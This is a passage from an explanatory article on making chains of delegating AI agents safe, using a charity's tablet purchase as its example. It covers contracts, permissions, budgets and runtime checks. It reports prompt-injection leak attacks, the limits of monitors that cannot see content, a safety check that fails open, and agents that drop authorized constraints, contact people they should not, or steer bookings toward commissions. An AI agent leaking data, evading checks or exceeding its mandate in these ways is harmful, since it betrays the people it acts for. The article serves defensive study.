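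Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked all of these proposals. In a further test, Qwen agents exchanged several messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in 9 with it, and all 45 legitimate tasks still succeeded.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content and length of messages can prevent such leaks, because it must treat a harmless comment and a secret alike when the sender, purpose, operation, declared data and destination are the same. In the tablet order, an agent that may send a supplier the delivery address could put the donors' bank details in the same message. A monitor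 that read the content stopped every leak in a separate set of 26 attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

The initial grant matters just as much, because attenuation cannot correct one that is too wide. When the grant included one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor had not changed.

*Overlaying Governance* starts from the user's existing permissions and proves that if an agent may use a resource, then some human has that permission, a valid chain of delegation leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable part of the organization. With about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The theorem limits the agent to what a human is permitted to do, which may be much more than the agent that delegated to it was supposed to pass on. Narrowing permissions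 at each link depends on conditions that someone must define for each domain, because the framework has no general way to decide which of two scopes is smaller.

### Budgets must be divided

An agent can give the same list of suppliers to two sub-agents without making anyone's permissions wider. It can't do the same with money, as the two search agents with ceilings of $40,000 each showed. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, apply a conservation law to every limited resource, including money, language-model tokens and web searches. If agent j consumes cⱼ of a resource and the whole system has a budget of B, then

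Σ cⱼ ≤ B.

An agent that delegates must therefore divide its budget into parts that add up to no more than the whole. If every agent does this, the combined budgets of the last agents in all the branches cannot exceed what the principal approved.

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning unspent money to a common pool. With a $40,000 budget and a 10% reserve, two search agents could receive $18,000 each. If the first spends $16,000, the pool grows from $4,000 to $6,000, and the second agent can ask for more.

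In one reported case from late 2025, two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. An experiment tested whether limits prevent such loops by running a pair of agents on 70 programming problems, one writing code and the other testing it. One condition had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and the other had no token budget and up to six rounds. The limits reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems, a real loss of several points remains quite possible.

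Another experiment tested delegation directly. An orchestrator divided a token budget among a researcher, an analyst and a reporter on 50 topics, and the allocations never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. A call's token count is available only when the call ends, so the system can prevent the next call but not interrupt the current one. In a third experiment, with 50 logic puzzles, agents with the strictest limits solved 70%, while those with the most generous solved 86%. In 24 simulated crises, contracts with a quality target and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% without a significant change in quality.

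The charity can have an exact guarantee for money because a payment system can refuse a transfer before it happens. To guarantee a token limit, the system would have to subtract the most tokens each call could use from the budget before starting the call.

### Connecting the original grant to the final action

A permission check can fail because something changes between the check and the action. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "supplier 9", and the next component replaces this name with a bank account number. If that component inserts an attacker's account number, its signature and a payment permit issued afterwards for that account are still valid, even though no component has verified that the account belongs to supplier 9.

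Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, require a checkable record that connects every outside effect to the original grant. They prove that a system has this property under seven conditions, assuming that nobody can break its cryptography:

1. The chain starts from a signed grant by a trusted issuer.
2. The original grant or an earlier component establishes every guarantee that a later component relies on.
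3. Every security-relevant field stays the same, or an independent party confirms that the change is valid.
4. Authority grows only through a separate grant, and data from an untrusted source can fill a protected field only if a trusted party has approved that exact value.
5. The permit and the final action agree on every detail, including the amount and the destination.
6. Immediately before acting, the system checks again that the permit is current, unused and not revoked.
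7. Every route to the same effect goes through these checks.

In the example, a trusted directory would have to sign a statement that the account belongs to supplier 9. The second condition uses an assume-guarantee contract for each component, a method that the next section explains.

Zheng and Yang created 32 types of fault and tested 20 variations of each in four settings, for a total of 2,560 attacks. They also tested 700 legitimate tasks and 200 ambiguous ones. CONTINUITY allowed no harmful effects, completed every legitimate task and referred every ambiguous one for review. The best of six partial systems allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks. It checked the request at a gateway and matched the final permit to the action, but did not connect the two checks.

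These results show that the software enforces its stated conditions. They do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because Zheng and Yang, founders of the security company ZAST.AI, designed the faults themselves and ran no language model. Zheng and Yang also switched off one check at a time. Removing the seventh condition made 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting harmful again, but removing the rule that authority can't grow had no such effect because other checks caught the same faults.

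### What these systems can promise about the goal

If their software works as designed and every action goes through it, these systems can guarantee that the payment agent uses only authority the charity granted, for a purpose the charity named, and within a budget that nobody counted twice. They can also guarantee that the payment the bank receives is the approved one.

But an agent can stay within all these limits and still buy 200 tablets that can't run the school's software. DelegateGuard does not infer what the user intended, and its purposes are labels such as "tablets/buy", which fit a bad purchase as well as a good one. Zheng and Yang state the same limitation for CONTINUITY, which would protect a payment to the wrong account if the trusted directory contained a mistake.

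The charity can turn some of its goal into permissions. It could approve a list of tablet models and have the payment system refuse any order without a signed quote that promises delivery by September 1. Like the welfare threshold, these rules remove bad options before any agent chooses. But they cover only the features that the charity thought of and software can check. If two approved models cost the same and only one is sturdy enough for seven-year-olds, the choice still depends on whether the search agent knows what the tablets are for.

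## Writing assume-guarantee contracts for delegating agents

An assume-guarantee contract states what an agent must deliver and what it may rely on to deliver it. A specification that covers only the first could require the search agent to choose an approved seller without requiring anyone to give it the list of approved suppliers. Stating both in advance lets the charity determine whether the search agent or an agent above it failed if the wrong seller is chosen.

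The method comes from industries such as car manufacturing, where one company assembles parts that many suppliers build separately. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that suppliers often have to redo work because nobody told them the conditions in which their part would operate. Under a contract, both sides must write those conditions down.

### Assumptions, guarantees and saturation

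A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A and G are both sets of runs. A contains the runs in which the agent's surroundings do what it relies on, and G contains the runs in which the agent delivers. If M is the set of runs that an agent can produce, the agent implements the contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A means all the runs outside A. In every possible run, either the agent delivers or its assumption has failed.

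Suppose the search agent assumes that it receives the approved list and guarantees a quote from a seller on that list. It breaks this contract only if it receives the list and returns a quote from an unlisted seller or no quote at all, so it can't break the contract if it never receives the list.

Two contracts can be written differently but impose the same requirements, because whatever G requires has no effect when the assumption A fails. The saturated form removes this ambiguity by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A. An agent implements a saturated contract exactly when M ⊆ G. The formulas below follow *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, by Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, and assume that every contract is saturated.

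A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The replacement relies on less and delivers at least as much. If the old search agent needed today's stock pages, a new one that can use week-old pages and returns equally good quotes can replace it. An agent that returns better quotes but needs a paid subscription to a price database can't, unless someone provides the subscription. The refinement of briefs in the previous section compared only what each brief allowed, so it would have missed the subscription requirement.

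### Why separately built agents fit together

When two agents work together, a run is possible only if both agents allow it. If the first agent's runs all lie in G₁ and the second's all lie in G₂, their joint runs lie in G₁ ∩ G₂. The developer of the search agent therefore doesn't need to see the payment agent's code, or even know who will write it.

The pair still needs something from the outside world, but less than the two agents need separately, because each may supply part of what the other relies on. Suppose the outside world guarantees E. Both assumptions hold if

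E ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂,

and the largest E that satisfies this is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). This gives the composition formula:

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

For a longer chain, one composes the result with the third contract, then the fourth. Benveniste and colleagues show that the grouping doesn't matter for assume-guarantee contracts, so the contract for the whole chain would be the same if one company combined the search and payment agents and sold them as a unit.

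### Contracts for the tablet order

The first contract, the charity's own, assumes that its list of approved suppliers is correct and that at least one of them can deliver 200 tablets by September 1 for at most $40,000. It requires that 200 tablets arrive from an approved supplier by that date and within that price. A first attempt at the agents' contracts might look like this.

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
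|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The request states the quantity, price ceiling, deadline and approved suppliers | Its brief repeats all four unchanged |
| Procurement agent | The brief states all four | The search agent receives all four, including every approved supplier |
| Search agent | It receives all four, and some supplier on the list can fill the order | By August 20, the payment agent has a quote from a listed supplier for 200 tablets at $40,000 or less, with delivery within 10 days of payment |
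| Payment agent | The quote comes from an approved supplier, the price covers all charges, and the account number belongs to that supplier | It pays the quoted amount to that account within one day |

The next step is to discharge every assumption, which means showing that another party's guarantee establishes it. The first three agents' assumptions about their instructions are easy to discharge, because the party directly above each agent guarantees the four items. The search agent also assumes that some supplier on its list can fill the order. Discharging this assumption involves both the charity, which assumes that such a supplier exists, and the procurement agent, which passes on the whole list.

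If the procurement agent shortened the list to eight suppliers, it might remove the only one with enough stock. The shorter list is a valid refinement of the permissions, but it would not discharge the search agent's assumption.

The payment agent's contract has two gaps. First, nobody guarantees that the price covers all charges. If the search agent passed on a quote for $39,500 and the seller then added $900 for delivery, the charity would pay $40,400 even though neither agent had broken its contract. The simplest fix is to make the search agent guarantee a price that includes delivery and tax. Second, no agent checks the account number.

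Comparing the composed contract with the charity's also shows that the composed guarantee ends with a payment, while the charity's ends with a delivery. All four agents could keep their promises, with the payment leaving on August 21 and delivery due on August 31, and the tablets could still fail to arrive because the seller broke its word. This gap doesn't appear as an undischarged assumption because no agent relies on the seller's honesty to do its own job. The charity can knowingly accept the risk by adding "suppliers keep their quoted delivery dates" to its own assumptions, or it can have another agent hold the money until the tablets arrive.

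### Finding the contract of a missing agent

The charity could guess what the agent that checks account numbers should promise. The quotient calculates it. If C is the contract that the whole system must satisfy and C₁ is the contract of the part that already exists, the quotient C/C₁ is the least demanding contract for the missing part. Any contract C′ that refines the quotient will do, and no other will:

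C′ refines C/C₁ exactly when C′ ⊗ C₁ refines C.

Benveniste and colleagues had reported that nobody knew a formula for this operation on assume-guarantee contracts. Íncer Romeo and colleagues supplied one:

C/C₁ = (A ∩ G₁, (A₁ ∩ G) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)).

The missing agent may rely on the whole system's assumptions and on the existing part meeting its contract. It must ensure that the existing part's assumptions and the overall guarantee hold.

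For the account number, let C assume that a trusted supplier directory is correct and guarantee that the money reaches the chosen supplier. The payment agent's contract C₁ assumes that the account number is right and guarantees to pay that account. According to the formula, the missing agent may rely on the directory and the payment agent, and must ensure that the account number is right and that the money reaches the supplier. Once the number is right, the payment agent gets the money to the supplier, so the missing agent only has to look up the account in the directory and stop the order if the number doesn't match.

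This least demanding contract relies entirely on the payment agent. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also calculate the most demanding contract that gives the same result when combined with C₁. An agent built to that contract would have to make sure the money arrives even if the payment agent fails, for example by checking with the bank and sending the payment itself. Every contract between these two formally gives the same composition, so the charity can choose how much redundancy it wants.

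A quotient always exists, but it may be useless. Suppose the tablets must be delivered by September 1, but the search agent's contract guarantees a quote on September 5. The missing agent would have to get the tablets delivered before the quote arrives. Its contract would allow only runs in which the charity's assumption fails or the search agent breaks its promise. An assessor should therefore check that at least one run satisfies A, G, A₁ and G₁ together before asking anyone to build the agent.

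### Contracts that nobody can break

If an agent's assumption never holds, the agent satisfies its contract whatever it does. Suppose the search agent assumes that its brief names a tablet model, and guarantees a quote for that model. The charity's request never names one, so the search agent could return a quote for 200 phone cases on every order and an audit would find no breaches.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026) test for an extreme form of this problem. They call a contract compatible if at least one run satisfies its assumption A. The test would catch an assumption that contradicts itself, such as a deadline both before and after September 1. It would pass the contract about model numbers, because a brief could name a model. The discharge step catches that contract, since no party guarantees a model number. A simple check on a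 running system is to count how often each assumption held, because a record of no breaches in 500 orders means little if the assumption held in none of them.

Contradictory guarantees cause a similar problem. Suppose one agent guarantees to pay in a single transfer, another guarantees to pay in two, and neither assumes anything. Then G₁ ∩ G₂ is empty, so by the composition formula the pair assumes nothing and has a guarantee that no behaviour can satisfy. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, this contract refines *any* contract the charity could write, even though in practice at least one agent will break its promise. The assessor must check that the composed guarantee is not empty before trusting a successful comparison.

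### When two agents rely on each other

The discharge step can also go wrong when assumptions are circular. Suppose the payment agent pays once the seller's sales agent has confirmed the order, and the sales agent confirms once it has received payment. Each agent's guarantee appears to discharge the other's assumption, so the assessor ticks both rows of the list. But both agents can keep their contracts by doing nothing, in which case the charity doesn't get its tablets.

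The composition formula avoids this mistake. Let c mean "the order is confirmed" and p mean "the seller is paid". In saturated form, the payment agent guarantees "p or not c", and the sales agent guarantees "c or not p". Together, these guarantees allow the runs where both events happen or neither does. The composed assumption is "c or p", so the pair will complete the order only if something outside it causes one of the two events first.

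Circular reliance is sometimes sound. Suppose the payment agent adds every seller it pays to a ledger, and the search agent takes its sellers from that ledger or from the approved list. The payment agent guarantees to record only approved sellers as long as the search agent has sent it only approved sellers so far. The search agent guarantees to send only approved sellers as long as the ledger has contained only approved sellers so far. If an unapproved seller ever got through, both agents' assumptions would have held until the first mistake, so the agent that made it would have broken its contract. Therefore, no unapproved seller gets through as long as both agents keep their contracts.

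This is induction over time, and it depends on three conditions:

- The ledger must contain only approved sellers at the start. One bad entry left over from last year would release the search agent from its promise.
- Each guarantee must last one step longer than the assumption behind it. If each agent promised only to behave correctly at the moments when the other did, both could go wrong in the same instant without either breaking its contract.
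- The guarantees must be safety properties, which forbid something. A breach of a safety property happens at a definite moment, so there is a first one. "The seller is eventually paid" has no such moment, because however long the seller has waited, the payment could still come tomorrow.

Misra and Chandy gave a rule of this form in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), for programs that exchange messages. Each process guarantees that its messages are correct up to and including the next one, as long as its inputs have been correct so far. Jones developed a similar method in the 1980s for programs that share data, as the two agents share the ledger. Benveniste and colleagues explain that a rely condition describes the interference a program must tolerate from others, and a guarantee condition limits what the program itself may do to the shared data. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications*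 (1995) contains a general theorem that makes the one-step delay part of a contract's meaning and allows an agent to rely only on the safety properties of the others in the circle.

To get the tablets paid for, one agent has to act without waiting for the other. The charity could authorize a small deposit, or a third party could hold the full amount and confirm that it has the money. A deadline alone doesn't end the deadlock, because both agents can wait until it passes. But an instruction such as "if no confirmation arrives within three days, report to the procurement agent" would give one of them something to do even if the other does nothing.

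### What programs check around a model call

Everything so far assumes that agents implement their contracts. Ordinary code can sometimes be proved to do this, but a language model's answer satisfies a condition reliably only if the surrounding program checks it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether programs make such checks. It found 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model, and traced the 917 kinds of output these calls produce. Of these outputs, 48% either decide what the program does next or run as code, and a person never sees 73% of that group.

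To find checks missing from the code, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe what each call was for, and a second agent derive the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. A third agent extracted the constraints that the code enforces, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results, in full or on samples.

The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. They covered 39% only partly, for some values or paths, and 15% not at all. Another 5% conflicted with what the code allowed, and the programs enforced 4% too late or too weakly. Although 82% of the calls had checks in code both before and after, only 5.3% met every constraint. The checks tended to cover a reply's form but not its meaning, such as whether it named an action the program had offered.

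One example is an optional safety check in Google's Gemini CLI. The program asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action. Later safeguards would have stopped the action if the check had reported an error, but they receive only an approval.

The 63% figure depends on a judgment about what each call needs, and other analysts might have listed somewhat different requirements. Most of the gaps are also harmless in practice. Weng and colleagues found a way to cause real damage through 7% of them. These gaps came from 60 distinct faults. The team triggered 38 of the faults, and small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases.

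The study matters for the discharge step because a request in a prompt is not a guarantee. No code verified 67% of the constraints that programs placed in prompts. If only the search agent's prompt restricts it to listed suppliers, the assessor should leave the payment agent's assumption undischarged until software compares the seller with the list. Chains increase the need for such checks. In six of the systems, model outputs fed other models in sequences of up to 12 steps, and counting outputs that reach a decision this way raises the 48% to 54%.

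### Checking contracts while agents run

ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. A rule might require a quote before a payment or limit the agent to two transfers. The software translates each assumption and guarantee into a small state machine that checks the calls one at a time. It blocks any call that would irreversibly violate a guarantee and records failed assumptions separately, so an operator can see which side was at fault.

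A promise such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" can't fail while the run continues. ContrAgent keeps it pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session and then marks it as failed if the confirmation is still missing. This check would still pass the two agents that wait for each other, because they never make a payment and so no confirmation is due. The charity would need another contract requiring a payment.

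Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test live enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. Company procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
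| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, as expected of a check that doesn't depend on the model. Contracts can only catch violations of the rules they contain, though. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs that broke a procedure. Giving the software perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded barely changed this figure, so the missed quarter reflects rules left out of the contracts.

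In a test with recorded attacks on 22 models, where attackers hid instructions in emails or web pages, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In most of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call for ContrAgent to block. Another test scored completed customer-service conversations. Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome in all four attempts at 25–60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Most of this gap came from one formal rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 completed between 19% and 59% of tasks four times without a violation.

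Rules about individual tool calls can be hard to get right when many combinations of calls are safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead lets the parties state only what must remain true, and requires the agent to prove that each call keeps it true. A program called the Airlock controls the agent's tools and checks each proof before the call runs. Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it takes a lot of searching.

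Each tool comes with a model of what it might do, including fees and outside events. The proof must show that every result the model allows satisfies the contract, in every situation the agent can't rule out from what it has seen. Suppose the charity has spent $31,000 of its $40,000 and the payment tool may add a fee of up to 2%. The agent can prove that a payment of $8,800 is safe, because the total is at most $39,976. It can't prove this for $8,900, which could bring the total to $40,078. The proof must also show that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise a call outside the model's range would pass automatically, for the same reason that an agent satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds.

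In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 and the hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's motive. It also holds the agency's €300 fee from the start and releases it when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, so the two sides don't get stuck waiting for each other.

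*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches machine-checked certificates to the structured data that a program extracts from a model's output. One kind of certificate requires stated conditions to hold before and after each action. In a test on a controlled file system, it blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions and no legitimate ones, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The 67% rate was well short of Koomullil's 95% target, and the missing conditions were identifiable from the log. Another kind checks an answer's claims against retrieved documents. It caught every contradiction inserted into a set of public test questions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers.

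Koomullil also combines certificates along a pipeline. If stage i tolerates an error of at most mᵢ in its input, and each stage j multiplies the error it receives by at most gⱼ, the largest safe error at the start is the smallest value of

mᵢ / (g₁ × g₂ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

If three stages each tolerate an input error of 0.4 and double the error they receive, they limit the error entering the pipeline to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so the pipeline as a whole tolerates only 0.1. Here the gains, the factors by which the stages amplify error, determine how accurate the first agent has to be.

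The three systems leave different things for the charity to verify by other means.

| System | What software checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | The order, number and arguments of tool calls | That the rules, which a model helped to draft and people reviewed, match the policy; that the software sees every call and result as it happened |
| Proof-carrying contracts | A proof that each call keeps the agreed conditions | The proof checker and the Airlock; the models of the tools; the verdicts of any expert the parties appoint, such as the one that rates hotels |
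| Certificates for pipelines | Stated conditions on structured data | Judgments by models or people, such as whether a passage supports a claim or a rewording keeps the meaning |

None of them yet carries out the full procedure for a chain like the charity's. Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work, and Ciliberto and colleagues develop their method for one agent under one contract. Koomullil's machine-checked proof covers two-stage pipelines, and the general case is specified but not yet checked. Someone would still have to review the agents' assumptions by hand, and again whenever an agent or its contract changed.

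The algebra also requires an agent to keep its contract in every run. By this standard, a search agent that returns a listed supplier in 98% of orders doesn't implement its contract. In the other 2%, the payment agent's assumption fails, so its own contract promises the charity nothing.

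## Measuring what each delegation loses

To calculate a guarantee for its chain, the charity needs measurements of its agents, which it can get only by running them. The assessor can run whole chains of different lengths and compare the results. Testing each agent separately on a correct brief would not show how it handles a brief that an earlier agent has damaged.

### A test that varies only the depth

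The assessor runs the same tasks through chains of one, two, four and eight links. With one link, the assistant buys the tablets itself. In the longer chains, each agent describes the job to the next in its own words, and the last one buys the tablets. Every chain uses the same model, tools and total budget.

A simulated market shows which of the request's known constraints the chain has lost. Suppose the charity states ten constraints, and the market has one seller that meets them all and ten cheaper sellers that each break exactly one. If the last agent buys from the seller that delivers in October, after the deadline, the chain has probably lost that constraint.

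The assessor compares the purchase with the charity's original request, not with the last agent's brief. If the procurement agent changes the deadline from September 1 to September 10 and the tablets arrive on September 8, the last agent has followed its brief, but the charity's tablets are late. Because a language model can act differently each time, the assessor also repeats every task several times at every depth.

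The assessor must set the delegation depth, because agents that choose it themselves delegate more when a task is hard. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents created an average of 6.69 sub-agents for easy tasks and 15.84 for hard ones. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), the average maximum depth on one benchmark was 2.9 for tasks that a single agent could also solve and 4 for tasks that only the delegating agent solved. If the agents chose the depth, comparing shallow runs with deep ones would partly mean comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

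*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models reviewed collections of files in 1,200 runs. Half the runs required sub-agents and half prohibited them. Requiring sub-agents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%. Delegation can produce gains as well as losses, so the test needs the one-link chain as a baseline.

The baseline may get worse as tasks get longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured how a single agent's accuracy declined on a bookkeeping task and how much a hand-off lost. From these measurements, it predicted that splitting the work would work better than using a single agent at depths of 20, 50 and 100, and it did. Depth here seems to mean task length, not the number of delegations. The assessor should therefore include both short and long tasks.

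Checking only the final purchase can also miss losses. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested a single agent under pressure from the user. In all fifteen runs, the agent made a database query that dropped an authorized constraint, but it contacted people it should not have in only two. An assessor needs a record of the intermediate steps to find such near misses. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose recording every message, tool call and delegation in a form that software can check against contracts to find the first step that broke one. They have not yet reported results.

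Some systems cannot run eight links without changes. *SearchSwarm* (2026) gives its sub-agents no delegation tool, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets a default depth limit of three.

### Telling the accumulation rules apart

Plotting the success rate against the number of links helps to show how losses combine. The table gives three invented results.

| Links | Geometric decline | Saturation | Sudden collapse |
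|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% | 85% |
| 8 | 43% | 64% | 20% |

Geometric decline occurs when every link keeps the same fraction of what reaches it. Saturation can occur when later agents repair some of the errors they inherit. Collapse can occur when errors amplify or the chain exceeds a limit, such as the amount of text an agent can handle. These three patterns are hard to distinguish by testing only chains of one and two links.

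Under geometric decline, doubling the number of links squares the success rate, so 81% falls to 66% and then to 43%. In the saturation column, squaring the four-link rate predicts 53% for eight links, but the actual rate is 64%. In the collapse column, the same calculation predicts 72%, but the actual rate is 20%.

However, averaging over tasks of different difficulty can produce a false saturation curve. Suppose each link succeeds 99% of the time on half the tasks and 70% of the time on the other half. The average success rates for chains of one, two, four and eight links are then about 85%, 74%, 60% and 49%. The curve flattens even though no agent has repaired any errors, because by eight links most of the hard tasks have failed and mainly easy ones remain. The assessor should therefore plot tasks of similar difficulty separately.

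### Relays of six agents

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, comes close to this test. Each original message contained twelve known facts, such as who owned a task, a deadline and a prohibition. Six agents in turn received only the previous agent's message and had to rewrite it in full in one of five formats. A strong model, called separately, then answered questions from each message, and software compared its answers with the original facts.

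When DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every format. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent put the message into its format. A partial repeat with mimo-v2.5-pro showed a similar pattern. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived, depending on the format.

The small model's curves also had different shapes. With ordinary prose and an instruction to keep every fact exact, 96.2% of the facts survived the first hop and 81.7% survived all six, close to the 79% that geometric decline would give. With JSON, a structured format with fixed fields, only 80.0% survived the first hop, but about 75% survived all six, far more than the 26% that geometric decline would give. An assessor who measured one hop and multiplied would therefore greatly underestimate how many facts survive with JSON.

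Zeng also replaced one correct name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name was still in the message after the sixth hop in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. This is expected, since nothing in the message could have revealed the right name.

These agents only had to copy, whereas the charity's agents must also plan, search and summarize. According to Zeng, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Zeng attributes such collapses to stages that transform content instead of copying it. When Zeng asked the strong agents to analyze each message before passing it on, they still lost almost nothing, but they did not have to change the message.

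Copying can fail over a longer chain too. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes agents that had to copy the user's prompt into each new sub-agent's brief and lost two of its instructions after dozens of delegations. In another system, which passed on the complete history automatically, an agent still found the information it needed after 69 delegations. These are single cases, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of loss.

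### Repeated edits to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, measured how errors accumulate over many more steps. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model may split a ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

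The team ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, each in a fresh session. They tested 19 models and scored each document from 0 to 100 by comparing its contents with the original.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. Python was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 after 20 edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but differed by nearly 16 points after 20, so a short test can't replace a long one.

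Average losses grow more slowly than a geometric rule predicts. If GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% on every round trip, it would score about 56 after ten, but it scored 71.5. After 100 edits it scored 58.7, compared with a predicted score of about 5. The mixture of easy and hard fields may explain part of this, as in the example of false saturation.

Scores declined much less smoothly in individual runs than in the averages. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. GPT 5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs. A user who checked only a few edits might find them nearly perfect and miss one that badly damaged the document.

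Microsoft later clarified the study's claims in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% on average for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success, user satisfaction or overall ability. It also says that production systems can reduce such losses with checks and specialized tools, and that the study's simple tool-using setup should not be taken as representative of them.

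The study also involves no delegation between agents. One model repeatedly edits its own output, with a correct new instruction each time. The results therefore show how a shared document might deteriorate as it passes along a chain, but not how the charity's request would. Its scores may soon be out of date, since GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

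### Lost information or a misunderstood goal

If the payment agent buys the wrong tablets, it may never have received the relevant constraint, or it may have misunderstood it. The assessor can investigate by running each chain in two versions, one where each agent sees only the brief from the agent above it, and one where it also sees the charity's original request. The difference in success rate estimates the harm from missing information.

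Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, made this comparison with 21 open-weight models on mathematics problems. The largest difference in their main tests was for gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline. It solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when they also saw the original problem. In a single call, the model solved 79.5%. Missing information therefore explains 40.5 of the 64.5 percentage points lost in the pipeline, and the other 24 have some other cause.

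In a control test on another set of problems, Bu and colleagues replaced almost all the words of the original problem with blanks. This recovered none of the loss, so the problem's content had made the difference, not the longer input. They also found that the missing content was often a relationship. The first stage of a three-stage pipeline had to list the problem's quantities and its question. When they told it to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well, gemma-3-12B's loss from missing information fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. A brief for the tablet order could fail in the same way if it listed a price and a date but left out the rule that the date matters more.

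Ao and colleagues describe the same distinction mathematically. They write the probability of failure as

V(H) + e(H),

where H is everything the agent knows, V(H) is the lowest failure rate that any agent could achieve with that knowledge, and e(H) is the extra failure from using it badly. Suppose a brief omits the deadline, and two sellers look equally good although only one can deliver on time. Even a perfect agent would choose wrongly half the time, so V is 50%. If the actual agent fails 60% of the time, e is 10%. A better model can reduce only e. To reduce V, the agent needs more information.

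Errors that remain when the agent can see the whole request may come from a misunderstood goal or a lack of competence. To tell which, the assessor can ask the agent simple questions before it acts, such as whether the charity would prefer late tablets from an approved supplier or on-time tablets from an unapproved one. A wrong answer suggests the agent has misunderstood the goal. If it answers correctly and then buys badly, a lack of competence is the more likely cause, although an agent's answers do not always match the aims behind its actions.

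### How much survives each tier

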